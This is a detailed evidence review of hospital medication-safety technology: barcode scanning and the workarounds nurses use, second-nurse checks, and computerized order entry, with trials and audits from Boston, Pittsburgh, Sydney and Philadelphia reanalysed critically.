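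Other studies of scanning have mostly found smaller or similar benefits. In the earlier studies that a Dutch team used to plan its own research, the combined error rate fell from 14.4% of observed doses to 9.9%. But *Information technology and medication safety* (van der Veen, 2018) describes a review in which three studies found a significant reduction in errors and one found a significant increase, mainly in wrong doses and wrong times. Van der Veen attributes the increase to poor training and workarounds.

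### Why nurses work around the scanner

A scanner can only prevent an error if the nurse uses it before she gives the drug. Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that she also has to finish with one patient before starting on the next, because drugs prepared in a batch can end up with the wrong patient.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, investigated why nurses often depart from this sequence. Between 2003 and 2006 they watched nurses at two American hospitals, interviewed staff at these and other hospitals, and analyzed a month of scanning records from four. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, many of them mundane. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some typical cases show how a small obstacle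 can disable a check:

- The computer cart is too big for the patient's room, so the nurse leaves it in the corridor and carries the scanner inside. If she scans the wrong patient, the warning appears on a screen she can't see.
- The patient is asleep or has no readable wristband, so the nurse scans a copy of the bar code attached to the doorjamb, her clipboard or her own sleeve.
- A dose requires four 50 mg tablets in separate packages. The nurse scans one package four times and doesn't find out that another contains a different strength.
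- The pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, but the system accepts only the code for a 40 mg tablet. The nurse has the right dose and can't record it without an override.

Nurses in the four hospitals overrode the system for 10.3% of 307,698 drug administrations. In bar-code administration, an override means recording a dose without a matching scan. The 10.3% includes both wrong-drug warnings that nurses dismissed and correct drugs with smudged labels, so it is a poor measure of how often nurses ignored a real error. It also leaves out some of the riskiest workarounds. When a nurse scans a spare wristband, the log records a correct check, so only someone in the room would notice the workaround.

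Staff still face obstacles to using barcode systems. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries, eight of which described workarounds. Staff complained of systems that logged them out too quickly, required too many clicks, or used similar beeps for a completed task and a wrong scan. Some felt guilty when they could not complete the required steps. Others thought scanning gave them a false sense of security because it verifies the label, not the contents of the package.

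### Whether workarounds lead to errors

Koppel and colleagues explained how each workaround could cause an error, but did not measure how often one did. To find out, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues had observers watch nurses give 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients in four Dutch hospitals (*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, 2018). According to their protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), the observers were pharmacy students who said they had come to monitor the ward's medication distribution system, so that the nurses would not change their behavior. After each round, the students compared their notes with the doctors' orders to find errors and with the ward's written procedures to find workarounds.

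*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports that observers saw workarounds in 63% of administrations, where the researchers had planned for 8%. The 2018 paper gives 66% for the same data. In more than a third of the administrations with workarounds, the nurse scanned nothing. Norwegian nurses broke the scanning rules about as often in a study described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021). Observers watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs and saw departures from policy in more than half of the observations.

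In the Netherlands, errors were more common when the nurse used a workaround, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). This is a ratio of odds rather than of error rates. If nurses made errors in 5% of doses without a workaround, for example, it would imply errors in about 14% of doses with one, which is slightly less than three times the rate.

The association is strong, but there are good reasons to doubt that workarounds caused all of the extra errors, most obviously workload. On wards with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times those on wards with five or fewer, and during the evening round they were 3.6 times those in the early morning. A nurse with too many patients may skip a scan and also forget a dose that scanning would not have reminded her to give. The protocol's planned adjustments included the hospital, the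 type of ward and the time of day, but not the number of patients per nurse.

Omitted doses made up 78% of the errors, doses of drugs nobody had ordered 8%, and wrong doses 6%. Scanning is best at catching a wrong drug or dose in the nurse's hand. It can help with omissions if the nurse works through the on-screen list of doses due, but not if the pharmacy failed to send the drug. In that case, the missing drug would explain both the omission and the absence of a scan.

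The definition of a workaround also varied, because the observers used each ward's own procedures. One hospital instructed nurses to leave a sleeping patient's drugs at the bedside, record them as given, and check at 2 a.m. Koppel and colleagues would have classed recording a dose before the patient takes it as a workaround, but in the Dutch study, a nurse who did this at that hospital was following the rules.

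It still seems likely that some workarounds cause errors, since a nurse who scans a bar code on a doorjamb bypasses the check on the patient's identity. The Dutch data can't show how many errors would disappear if every nurse scanned properly. A hospital could estimate this better by fixing some causes of workarounds, such as oversized carts and missing wristbands, on some wards before others and observing both groups. Telling nurses to comply would be a worse test, and probably a worse remedy, because they would still have the same carts and the same number of patients.

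The nurses knew someone was watching them, but not exactly why. This probably made them more careful, so the true rate of workarounds may be higher than 63%. The observers were supposed to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. That is reassuring, but 5,793 doses are too few to rule out rare but dangerous errors, and the observers were pharmacy students who may not have recognized every danger.

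### A second nurse

Koppel and colleagues found that nurses sometimes used an override to bypass the second nurse's check on high-risk drugs. They also found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed the dose without looking at it, so two signatures in the record don't prove that both nurses checked.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second check for 3,563 of these doses, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36. For more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. Where the rules required a double check, errors were about as common with one as without (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

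Second checks may still reduce errors despite this result. Nurses skipped or failed to complete a required check for only 231 doses, so the comparison was imprecise and is compatible with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. Independent checks were too rare to evaluate. Errors were less common when nurses chose to do a second check that the rules did not require (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may check more attentively when they have decided that a dose needs it, or the nurses who ask for a second check may already be more careful.

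## Trials and record audits of computerized ordering

Researchers who observe pharmacists and nurses usually treat the doctor's order as correct. Researchers have studied whether ordering software improves the orders themselves by comparing hospital units before and after it was introduced, or by auditing patients' records for errors. A simple before-and-after comparison shows only the net effect of the errors the software prevented and those it added. Some audits count the two separately and also record whether anyone on the ward had noticed each error.

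### Serious errors in Boston

In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998), Bates, Leape and colleagues studied six medical and surgical units at Brigham and Women's Hospital for six months before it introduced computerized order entry and for nine months afterwards. The hospital was one of the two in the 1993 surveillance study, and its own staff had built the software. The researchers counted serious errors that nobody intercepted, meaning those that injured a patient or that reached a patient and could have caused injury.

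These errors fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Most of the drop was in errors that did no harm, which fell from 5.99 to 0.98. Preventable injuries fell only from 4.69 to 3.88, which could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.37). This contrast is puzzling because whether an overdose hurts a patient is often a matter of luck, so software that stopped five in six of the harmless errors should also have stopped a good share of the harmful ones. Perhaps there were too few injuries for the effect to show, or the injuries came from mistakes of judgment that the software had no rule for.

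It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better orders. Errors declined at every stage, including stages where ordering software has little direct effect. Legible, complete orders may make the later steps easier, but the hospital could have changed in other ways, and no units stayed on the old system for comparison. The study randomly assigned half of the units to also receive a team intervention, which included a new role for pharmacists, but it made no further difference.

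Kaushal and Bates describe a second study at the same hospital, published in 1999. It followed three medical units through four periods of seven to ten weeks in different years. The first period came before order entry, and in each later period doctors used a more sophisticated version of the software.

| Per 1,000 patient-days | Before | First version | Second version | Third version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
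| Medication errors, except missed doses | 142 | 51.2 | 74.0 | 26.6 |
| Potential ADEs that staff intercepted | 15.8 | 31.3 | 59.4 | 0.5 |
| Potential ADEs that staff did not intercept | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Errors fell by 81% overall, but the number of potential adverse drug events that staff intercepted nearly quadrupled before falling almost to zero. A badly structured screen for ordering potassium chloride, which is dangerous in overdose, caused the rise. Doctors made 77 potassium dose errors under the first version and 101 under the second. Staff intercepted 82 and 106 potential adverse drug events in those periods, so nearly all the interceptions seem to have been of potassium orders. These errors stopped once the hospital revised the screen.

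Without the potassium errors, the error rate would have been about 22, 17 and 27 per 1,000 patient-days under the three versions, rather than falling steadily. Most of the benefit therefore came with the first version, and the later fall in the total error rate was largely due to fixing a fault that the software had introduced.

The catch rate fell as safety improved. Before computerized order entry, staff intercepted 27 serious errors and missed 13, a catch rate of about two-thirds. Under the third version of the system, they intercepted one and missed two. A rate based on three errors means little, but the higher catch rate did not make the earlier period safer, because staff missed more serious errors then.

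Kaushal and Bates cautioned that hospitals with home-built systems were unusually committed to them, and that hospitals buying a commercial product might not do as well. One children's hospital that installed a commercial system did much worse. In *Effect of computer order entry on prevention of serious medication errors*, its non-intercepted serious errors fell by only 7%, and injuries from errors did not fall. According to PSNet, dosing errors did not decrease either, although the system had features meant to prevent them.

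Averages across hospitals look closer to the Boston result. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled hospital studies and found about half as many preventable ADEs (risk ratio 0.47) and medication errors (0.46) with order entry as with paper. This is good evidence that order entry usually helps, but it is a poor guide to the effect at a particular hospital, because results in the Boston units and the children's hospital differed so much.

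### Deaths after a six-day installation

A children's hospital in Pittsburgh installed a commercial order entry system throughout the building in six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) examined the records of 1,942 children whom other hospitals had transferred there for specialized care. The death rate rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) in the 13 months before the installation to 6.57% (36 of 548) in the five months after it, although the researchers had expected it to fall. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After the researchers adjusted for other factors that predicted death, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the software (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

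The explanations offered for the higher mortality mostly concern how the system changed clinicians' work, rather than wrong drugs or doses. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) mentions the extra time it took to give drugs through the system. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, add that doctors spent time placing orders instead of caring for patients, and that drugs had been moved from the bedside to the central pharmacy. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said in *Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* that he would call such software "not ready for prime time" if it were up to him.

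If delay was the cause, an audit of the orders could have missed the problem, because an order can be correct even when the drug arrives too late. This is a serious weakness in judging ordering software by counting prescribing errors.

Chance is unlikely to explain a rise this large, but factors other than the software might. The five-month and thirteen-month periods did not cover the same seasons, and children's illnesses vary with the season. The hospital also moved its drugs to the pharmacy, which may have mattered more than the software. A hospital can make either change without the other.

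Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in intensive care deaths in the 13 months after another children's hospital installed the product used in Pittsburgh. Leaders from the two hospitals had met beforehand to work out what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. The second hospital prepared standard order sets so that doctors could enter orders faster, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Sittig, Ash and Zhang (2006), in *Lessons from "unexpected increased mortality after implementation"*, also drew lessons from the Pittsburgh paper about how to introduce such systems.

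Deaths fell 20% at a third children's hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, in the 18 months after it introduced order entry in 2007, according to the hospital's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010). The confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could be close to zero, and the hospital acknowledged that its other initiatives may have contributed. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* credits careful preparation and the experience of earlier hospitals for the drop. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* reports that deaths did not change in the year after order entry among critically ill adults and children arriving at a Minneapolis emergency department.

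These results suggest that the way a hospital introduces order entry can matter more than the product it buys. The hospital in Del Beccaro's study avoided a rise in deaths after changing the practices that Pittsburgh's staff blamed, as one would expect if those practices had done the damage, so the results don't show that Pittsburgh was a fluke. The Stanford result doesn't show that the software saved lives by preventing medication errors, because nobody traced the avoided deaths to errors that doctors would otherwise have made.

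### Errors removed and errors added in Sydney

Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, tried to count both the errors the systems prevented and the errors they introduced at two teaching hospitals. Three pharmacists from outside the hospitals reviewed inpatients' medication charts every day, covering 1,923 admissions before the systems were introduced and 1,368 after. At one hospital, one ward received Cerner Millennium while three others stayed on paper. At the other, two wards received MedChart, with no comparison wards.

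Total errors fell by 57.5% to 66.1% on the three wards with software and by 11% to 20% on the paper wards, where the drop could have been due to chance. The auditors distinguished procedural errors, such as unclear or incomplete orders, from clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. Procedural errors fell by more than 90%, as one would expect of software that requires complete, typed orders, but clinical errors rose.

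They called an error system-related only if another cause, such as ignorance of the drug, was unlikely. For example, they blamed the menu if a patient's chart contained a drug that made no sense for her illness but was next to a sensible one on the menu. Their counts can be used to calculate a separate balance for each kind of error. In the table, "removed" means the drop in errors that were not system-related, and the figures are rounded.

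| Errors per 100 admissions | On paper | Removed | Added by the software | With software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All prescribing errors | 406 | 299 | 57 | 164 |
| Clinical errors | 102 | 20 | 56 | 139 |
| Serious errors of either kind | 25 | 13 | 2 | 14 |

The software removed about five errors for every one it added overall, but it added nearly three clinical errors for every one it removed. Even the removal of those 20 clinical errors may not have been due to the software, because clinical errors also fell by about a fifth on the wards that stayed on paper. Neither hospital had switched on much decision support. Cerner checked for allergies and only the most severe drug interactions, and MedChart's interaction alerts were off.

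Serious errors are the best guide to what patients gained. They fell by 44% with the software, compared with a statistically insignificant 17% on the paper wards. About two-thirds of the 44% fall came from fewer procedural errors. Serious clinical errors also fell, but that drop could have been due to chance. The clearest benefit was therefore that nurses and pharmacists no longer had to work out what dangerous, incomplete orders meant.

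In *The safety of electronic prescribing*, Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013) returned to the 629 admissions to the wards with software. They reported 1,164 prescribing errors and classed 493 (42.4%) as system-related. The earlier paper had reported 1,029 errors for the same admissions, 358 of them system-related. Both totals rose by 135, the number of system-related timing errors in the 2013 paper, so the researchers seem to have added this category.

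Some timing errors are trivial. MedChart scheduled morning doses for 8:00 by default, and the hospital expected doctors to change this to 7:00 for metformin, a diabetes drug that patients should take with breakfast. Other errors could matter because they delay treatment. If a doctor ordered a daily antibiotic at 3 p.m. and kept the default time, the patient would get no dose until the next morning.

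The paper's abstract compares 220 errors prevented per 100 admissions with 78 generated. The 220 is already the net reduction, so subtracting 78 to get 142 would count the new errors twice. Errors unrelated to the software fell by 299 per 100 admissions and the software added 78, so the total fell from 406 to 185. Doctors therefore made about one new error for every four that disappeared.

### How the software led doctors into errors

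To find out how a system-related error had happened, the auditors sometimes tried to re-create the order on the screen. They traced nearly all of the 493 errors to three activities:

- **Selecting (43.4%).** The doctor chose the wrong item from a menu. One doctor ordered a salt solution into the space around the spinal cord instead of into a vein. More often, the tablet did not fit the dose, as with an 80 mg oxycodone tablet for a patient who should have had 50 mg.
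- **New tasks (32.0%).** The doctor failed to do something that paper had never required, such as changing a default time or ordering a separate reminder to take off a skin patch. This group also includes errors due to the system's limitations and eight that came from faulty ready-made orders.
- **Editing (21.1%).** The doctor changed an existing order and got part of it wrong. One wanted 1 ml of nystatin, an antifungal drug, as oral drops four times a day. The cream was at the top of a long menu, and after some editing the order called for 10 ml of cream every four days.

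The remaining 3.4% arose when doctors built an order from scratch. Westbrook and colleagues' abstract gives a rate of 32 errors per 100 admissions for new tasks, but their counts come to about 25, although the 32.0% share is correct.

The two products encouraged different mistakes. Most doctors using MedChart assembled each order from separate menus, while Cerner steered them toward ready-made orders they could edit. Wrong tablet strengths made up a third of the system-related errors in MedChart but only 3% in Cerner. Cerner had more wrong-route errors, such as an inhaled asthma drug ordered as an injection.

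Westbrook and colleagues conclude that MedChart produced selection errors at four times Cerner's rate, and recommend designs with fewer menus. The fourfold figure is an odds ratio comparing how likely a system-related error was to be a selection error in each system. Doctors made 38 selection errors per 100 admissions with MedChart and 22 with Cerner, less than a twofold difference. They made more system-related errors overall with Cerner, 101 per 100 admissions against 71. The Cerner ward treated older patients, while the MedChart wards treated psychiatric and heart patients, so neither comparison shows which product was safer.

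The hospitals used the findings to move common choices to the top of long menus, change some default times and correct the eight faulty ready-made orders. MedChart's vendor also made the system's ready-made orders easier to find.

The auditors found signs that staff had caught 66 of the 493 errors, or 13.4%. Hospital pharmacists had found 34 and other staff 32. The other 427, about 68 per 100 admissions, showed no sign that anyone had caught them. Most of these were minor. The auditors rated 11 system-related errors as potentially serious, and staff had found three of them, including the spinal order, which a nurse noticed. The eight that staff had not found were slightly more than one per 100 admissions. In one of the eight, a doctor trying to stop warfarin, an anti-clotting drug, cancelled the entry for its target range instead, and the patient received another dose.

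The number of uncaught errors could be higher, because auditors can't recognize every slip. If a doctor clicks on the wrong drug and it is a reasonable treatment for the patient, the order looks deliberate. A ward pharmacist would also find such errors hard to notice.

### A randomized trial in a children's hospital

None of these studies randomly assigned wards or patients to order entry. The study closest to a proper experiment took place at a 310-bed children's hospital in New South Wales that replaced its paper charts in 2016. The hospital had already decided to install the software, so researchers could not keep some wards on paper permanently, but they could randomize the order in which the wards switched.

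Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, used a stepped-wedge design. They grouped nine wards into eight clusters, and a computer drew the order in which the clusters started using the software, one each week. The trial lasted 11 weeks. Each ward supplied data from before and after its switch, and in the middle weeks the researchers could also compare wards still using paper with wards using the software at the same time. Intensive care and cancer wards did not take part.

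Pharmacists independent of the hospital then reviewed 26,369 orders from the trial and 8,891 from a sample of patients a year later. They rated how badly each clinical error could have harmed the child. An error counted as a potential adverse drug event (ADE) if it could have led to harm requiring treatment, or worse.

The researchers planned the trial around an expected 60% fall in errors. In the first 70 days of use, the rate of clinical errors hardly changed (adjusted rate ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.21), and potential ADEs rose by 62% (28% to 104%). Wrong doses, wrong routes and duplicate orders all became more common. Doctors had completed mandatory training and shown they could use the system, and support staff were on the wards. But in interviews, staff described inexperience and trouble with the software during those weeks.

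The size of the increase depends on the statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, potential ADEs rose by about a third, from 3.66 to 4.85 per 100 orders, rather than by 62%. The paper-chart patients were younger on average because of the sequence in which the wards switched, and more of the software orders came from the later weeks. The researchers had to estimate how errors would have changed over those weeks without the software, and they had limited data from eight clusters and 11 weeks. Both figures suggest more danger, but the 62% is less certain than a result from simple randomization of patients would be. It also covers only an early period of use, in which the first wards to switch had ten weeks to get used to the software and the last had about three weeks at most.

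The increase did not show up in injuries. Expert panels judged that errors had harmed 21 children during the trial, most of them mildly or moderately. The rate of errors that caused harm was 1.45 per 1,000 orders on paper and 1.55 with the software. With only 40 such errors in all, the trial could have missed a substantial difference. The panels also relied on records, which may have left out symptoms or their link to a drug.

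A year after the installation, the clinical error rate was 36% lower than under paper ordering (rate ratio 0.64, 0.56 to 0.72), and the rate of errors with high-risk drugs was 33% lower. Wrong frequencies and routes had fallen by more than half. Potential ADEs had returned to about their old level (0.93, 0.72 to 1.19). The software seems to have reduced errors overall much more than dangerous ones. The year-later result is weaker evidence than the trial itself because every ward had the software by then, so the researchers could compare only with the past.

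Duplicate orders were still 48% more common than on paper. Pharmacists working on the study attributed this to doctors entering a new order to correct an old one and forgetting to stop the old one. On a paper chart, the two orders might be a few lines apart. Some drugs also stayed on separate paper charts, so a doctor looking at the screen could order a drug the child was already getting.

### What staff caught and missed in the trial

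The reviewing pharmacists recorded any sign that staff had detected an error, such as a note correcting an order. They found such signs for 9.3% of errors with paper ordering, 15.4% in the first 70 days of the software and 17.3% a year later. Multiplying these shares by the error rates estimates how many errors staff caught and how many they missed.

| Per 100 orders | Paper | First 70 days | One year later |
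| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical prescribing errors | 14.5 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| With evidence of detection | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Without evidence of detection | 13.2 | 14.9 | 9.7 |

The rates in this table are not adjusted for age, ward and time. A year later, the error rate was 19% below the paper rate before adjustment and 36% below it after adjustment. The table is therefore a rough guide to how many errors went uncaught, but a poor measure of how much the software changed that number.

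In the first 70 days of computerized ordering, staff caught twice as many errors per 100 orders as they had on paper, but they also missed more. A year later, staff missed about 3.5 fewer errors per 100 orders than they had on paper. Roughly three-quarters of that improvement came from doctors making fewer errors, and a quarter from the higher detection rate.

Even that quarter may partly reflect better records. Software can keep a record of a cancelled or altered order that is easier to find than a correction on a paper chart, so reviewers may have found more evidence of detection even if staff were no more watchful. The early rise to 15.4% looks especially suspicious, since staff were then struggling with an unfamiliar system. But detection may also have improved, because typed orders are easier to check than handwriting and people may have been looking for mistakes in a new system. The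 trial can't separate these explanations.

### Why catch rates differ so much

A Boston study found that staff intercepted 48% of ordering errors in 1993, and a similar study on children's wards found that they intercepted 78% of potentially harmful prescribing errors. The Australian audits found evidence of detection for only 9% to 17% of errors. The studies counted different errors and used different methods to identify catches, so the gap probably doesn't mean that Australian staff were several times worse at noticing mistakes.

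The American figures cover only errors that hurt a patient or could have, while the Australian figures include a metformin dose scheduled an hour late and a 5 mg tablet chosen for a 4 mg dose. A nurse has little reason to call a doctor about the late metformin and may deal with the wrong tablet by finding the right ones. In the children's trial, reviewers thought that 73% of the errors could have caused, at worst, temporary harm that needed only monitoring.

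If staff concentrate on dangerous errors, they should catch a larger share of serious errors than of others. In the 2013 audit, staff had found three of the 11 serious system-related errors (27%) and 63 of the other 482 (13%). This is only weak support, because 11 errors are too few to establish a difference. Even 27% is well below Boston's 48%.

A larger part of the gap may come from catches that leave no record. Boston's investigators questioned the staff, but an auditor reading charts months later can't see that a nurse doubted a dose, held it and reminded the doctor in the corridor. The Sydney auditors reviewed the wards' current charts, but they sometimes reached a chart before the ward pharmacist did, so any error the pharmacist found later that day would have counted as undetected.

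The children's trial offers indirect evidence that many bad orders never reached the patient. Reviewers identified 1,165 potential ADEs. Before sending cases to the harm panels, the researchers excluded errors that had never reached a child, such as a wrong dose that no nurse gave. The panels reviewed 368 errors. If the rest were all excluded for that reason, about two-thirds of the potentially harmful orders were never carried out, even though reviewers had found signs of detection for no more than about 15% of all errors.

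That would bring the trial much closer to the American results, but a mistaken order can go unused without anyone noticing the mistake. A child may have gone home before the dose was due, or never needed a painkiller ordered "as needed." A nurse may have carried out one of two duplicate orders without realizing that the other was a mistake. Two-thirds is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the share of dangerous errors that staff intercepted in the trial than as an estimate.

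The American rates may also be too high, since Boston's investigators were sure that they had missed some errors.

Some of the difference is probably real, because the hospitals arranged their checks differently. In Boston, nurses checked the clerks' copies of orders, a step the Sydney hospitals did not have. Sydney's pharmacists visited the wards only on weekdays during business hours, and nurses could give a drug before a pharmacist had seen the order, so fewer people could catch an error made on a Friday night.

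Given the audits, staff are unlikely to correct anywhere near half of ordinary prescribing errors. For dangerous errors, the true correction rate is probably well above 17%, but the records can't show how far above. Observers watched nurses give drugs during the children's trial. Matching the observers' notes with the audited orders would show how many of the wrong orders nurses carried out, how many they changed without writing anything down, and how many never came due.

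## Interviews and surveys on errors that ordering software facilitates

Auditors can often see that an order is wrong, but they can seldom tell from the record why the doctor entered it. The most direct way to find out is to ask the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who use the software.

*Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known study of this kind. It took place at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia that had used an ordering system called TDS since 1997. The researchers began by asking about stress and the sources of prescribing errors in general, without focusing on the software, but interns and residents mentioned it in their answers. The researchers held 32 interviews and five focus groups, shadowed doctors and nurses, and watched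 pharmacists review orders. They also wrote a questionnaire, which 261 interns and residents completed (88% of those who regularly ordered drugs through the system).

The researchers identified 22 ways the software made errors more likely. Ten arose because the hospital's computer systems scattered information or did not share it, and 12 because the screens and their rules did not match how staff worked.

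### How a screen leads to a wrong order

Suppose a resident orders a drug she rarely uses. The screen lists it in units of 10 mg because the pharmacy stocks that size, but she takes 10 mg to be a normal dose and orders that. The usual dose is 20 or 30 mg, so her patient gets too little.

In TDS, ordering a drug and cancelling one were separate tasks, so changing a dose carried a different risk. A doctor changing a patient's doses from every eight hours to every six had to enter the new order, then find the old one and cancel it. If the doctor forgot to cancel it, both orders stayed active, and the patient was due seven doses a day instead of four. The old order could be hard to find, since viewing all of one patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens. A doctor who had seen only some of those screens could also order a drug that duplicated or conflicted with another. Only the pharmacy's computer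 gave interaction warnings, so a pharmacist who saw one had to phone the doctor, and both groups said these calls caused tension.

Some patients also went without a drug they needed. Doctors had to get approval for many antibiotics, usually for three days at a time. On the second day, staff put a reminder sticker on the paper chart. But doctors ordering drugs mostly looked at the electronic record, which had no reminder, so the approval could run out and the antibiotic could stop without their noticing. Some of these gaps in treatment lasted indefinitely because nobody knew whether the doctor had meant to stop the drug.

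Surgery created a similar problem. The software cancelled a patient's existing drugs when the operation took place, and it held any new orders until a recovery nurse activated them. Even then, the pharmacy sent nothing until the doctor returned to the system to reactivate each drug, a step that surgical residents said they sometimes overlooked. In one case, staff missed a transplant patient's anti-rejection drug for six days. The drug was not on the hospital's standard list, so the doctor had to enter it in a separate part of the system. The order did not appear among the patient's other drugs and never reached the pharmacy.

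Some of these errors are easier for a colleague to catch than others. A pharmacist can see two orders for the same drug and ask which one the doctor wants, but when an antibiotic order lapses, the pharmacist has no order to review and the nurse has no dose to question.

The software could also weaken a check by showing its warnings too late. TDS displayed allergy warnings only after the doctor had placed the order, so acting on a warning meant cancelling the order and starting again. Some residents ignored the warnings and said the timing encouraged them to rely on pharmacists to check for allergies. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, but Koppel and colleagues did not report how many of those rejections involved errors that the software had encouraged.

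### What the residents reported

The questionnaire asked how often certain problems had come up in the previous three months.

| Problem | At least once | A few times a week or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the screen to find a low dose of an unfamiliar drug | 73% | 38% |
| Used the screen to find the dose range of an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% |
| Cancelled a drug hours late because of scattered displays | 51% | 22% |
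| Saw a gap in antibiotic treatment because of late reapproval | 83% | 40% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
| Was unsure of a patient's drugs because of multiple displays | 72% | 46% |
| Ordered late because the system was down | 84% | 47% |
| Had trouble specifying a drug or ordering a non-standard one | 92% | 55% |

The residents' answers don't support the paper's abstract, which says that three-quarters of residents observed each of these risks and that this indicates the risks occurred at least weekly. Three-quarters is roughly the average share who had encountered each problem at least once in three months. For most of the problems, fewer than half of the residents encountered them a few times a week.

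The percentages also don't measure how many errors occurred. Several residents on one team could all have reported the same antibiotic gap. In a summary for policymakers, *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (2005), Koppel fairly calls relying on the screen for a dose an incorrect use of the display, but a resident who did so may still have ordered the right dose.

### The dispute over the study

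Critics objected to the study within weeks. *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) reported that the vendor, Eclipsys, called TDS a first-generation system that it no longer sold. The hospital had replaced TDS in 2004. Two consultants called the study "disingenuous at best" in a letter to the journal, according to California Healthline's *CPOE Study Draws Strong Reaction From Medical, IT Community*.

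David Bates, who had led the Boston trial of order entry, made the most detailed case against the study. Bates (2005), in *Computerized physician order entry and medication errors*, objected that the researchers had measured perceptions of errors, which may not match the number of errors. They had also not counted the errors that the software prevented, so they could not tell whether the total had risen or fallen. His own team had counted both and found a net drop of more than 80%. He noted that the press had nonetheless taken the study to mean that order entry increases errors, a claim that appeared in a press release from the journal but not in the study itself.

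Koppel replied that the paper had already disclosed these limits. He accepted that many newer systems had fewer of the problems he had found, but told Chin that he had seen newer systems create problems of their own. He also told California Healthline that the hospital's version had been updated only months before the study began. The paper argued there was no reason to think TDS was worse than its competitors. Bates saw plenty of reasons, starting with the number of screens that TDS, a 1960s design, required for a single task.

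Bates was right about the error rate, and Koppel did not claim otherwise. Bates was probably also right that TDS was worse than newer software. If so, the percentages in the table don't apply to other hospitals. But studying an old system can still reveal a lasting problem. Pharmacists at the Australian children's hospital said that the duplicate orders that persisted a year after it gave up paper came from the same slip as in Philadelphia.

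Bates also objected that many of the problems had little to do with the software, and that the hospital should simply have corrected the misleading doses. His own hospital had made thousands of changes to its system after installing it. This objection is close to the position of Koppel and colleagues, who had urged hospitals to look for such problems aggressively and fix them. Much of the remaining disagreement was about publicity, which critics feared would lead hospitals to delay buying order entry systems. That fear may have been reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether residents mistook stock sizes for doses.

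The two sides were also comparing different things. In *Defending Computerized Physician Order Entry From Its Supporters* (2006), Koppel complained that claims for order entry often include the benefits of decision support. Bates's 80% included those benefits, while the doctors' screens in Philadelphia did not even show interaction warnings. A hospital's software could have prevented far more errors than it caused and still had every problem on Koppel's list.

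The study therefore showed that these sources of error existed at one hospital and that many of its doctors encountered them. It didn't determine how often they led to a wrong order, how many of those orders colleagues caught, or whether patients would have been safer with paper orders.

An opinion survey can just as easily mislead in the software's favor. In *Transforming quality use of medicines in Saudi Arabia* (2026), 91% of the physicians surveyed agreed that electronic prescribing reduces medical errors. They were judging the software's benefits, while the Philadelphia residents had answered questions about its faults. Both groups could have been right, but neither had counted errors.

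### Evidence from other hospitals

Fieldwork at other hospitals helps to answer the objection that Philadelphia was a special case. *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007) describes visits to five American hospitals in 2004 and 2005, where a team interviewed 32 people and observed staff for 390 hours. The hospitals, which included Bates's own, used a mix of home-built and commercial systems.

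The team sorted what it found into nine types of unintended consequence. One type was new kinds of error, such as clicking on the drug or patient next to the intended one in a list. Some of the other types could lead to errors less directly. The team described an "illusion of communication", in which people assume that the right colleague will see and act on whatever they enter in the computer. For example, a doctor might enter an urgent order without telling the nurse about it.

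The researchers then telephoned representatives of 176 hospitals that used order entry and asked how important eight of the nine types had been there. New kinds of error ranked low, even though the question about them was slightly leading and began by suggesting that order entry may have created new safety issues. Only 47% of respondents rated them moderately to very important, compared with 88% for changes in workflow, and 9% had seen no new kinds of error. But changes in workflow are obvious to everyone, and a single informant may hear about few of the errors on the wards.

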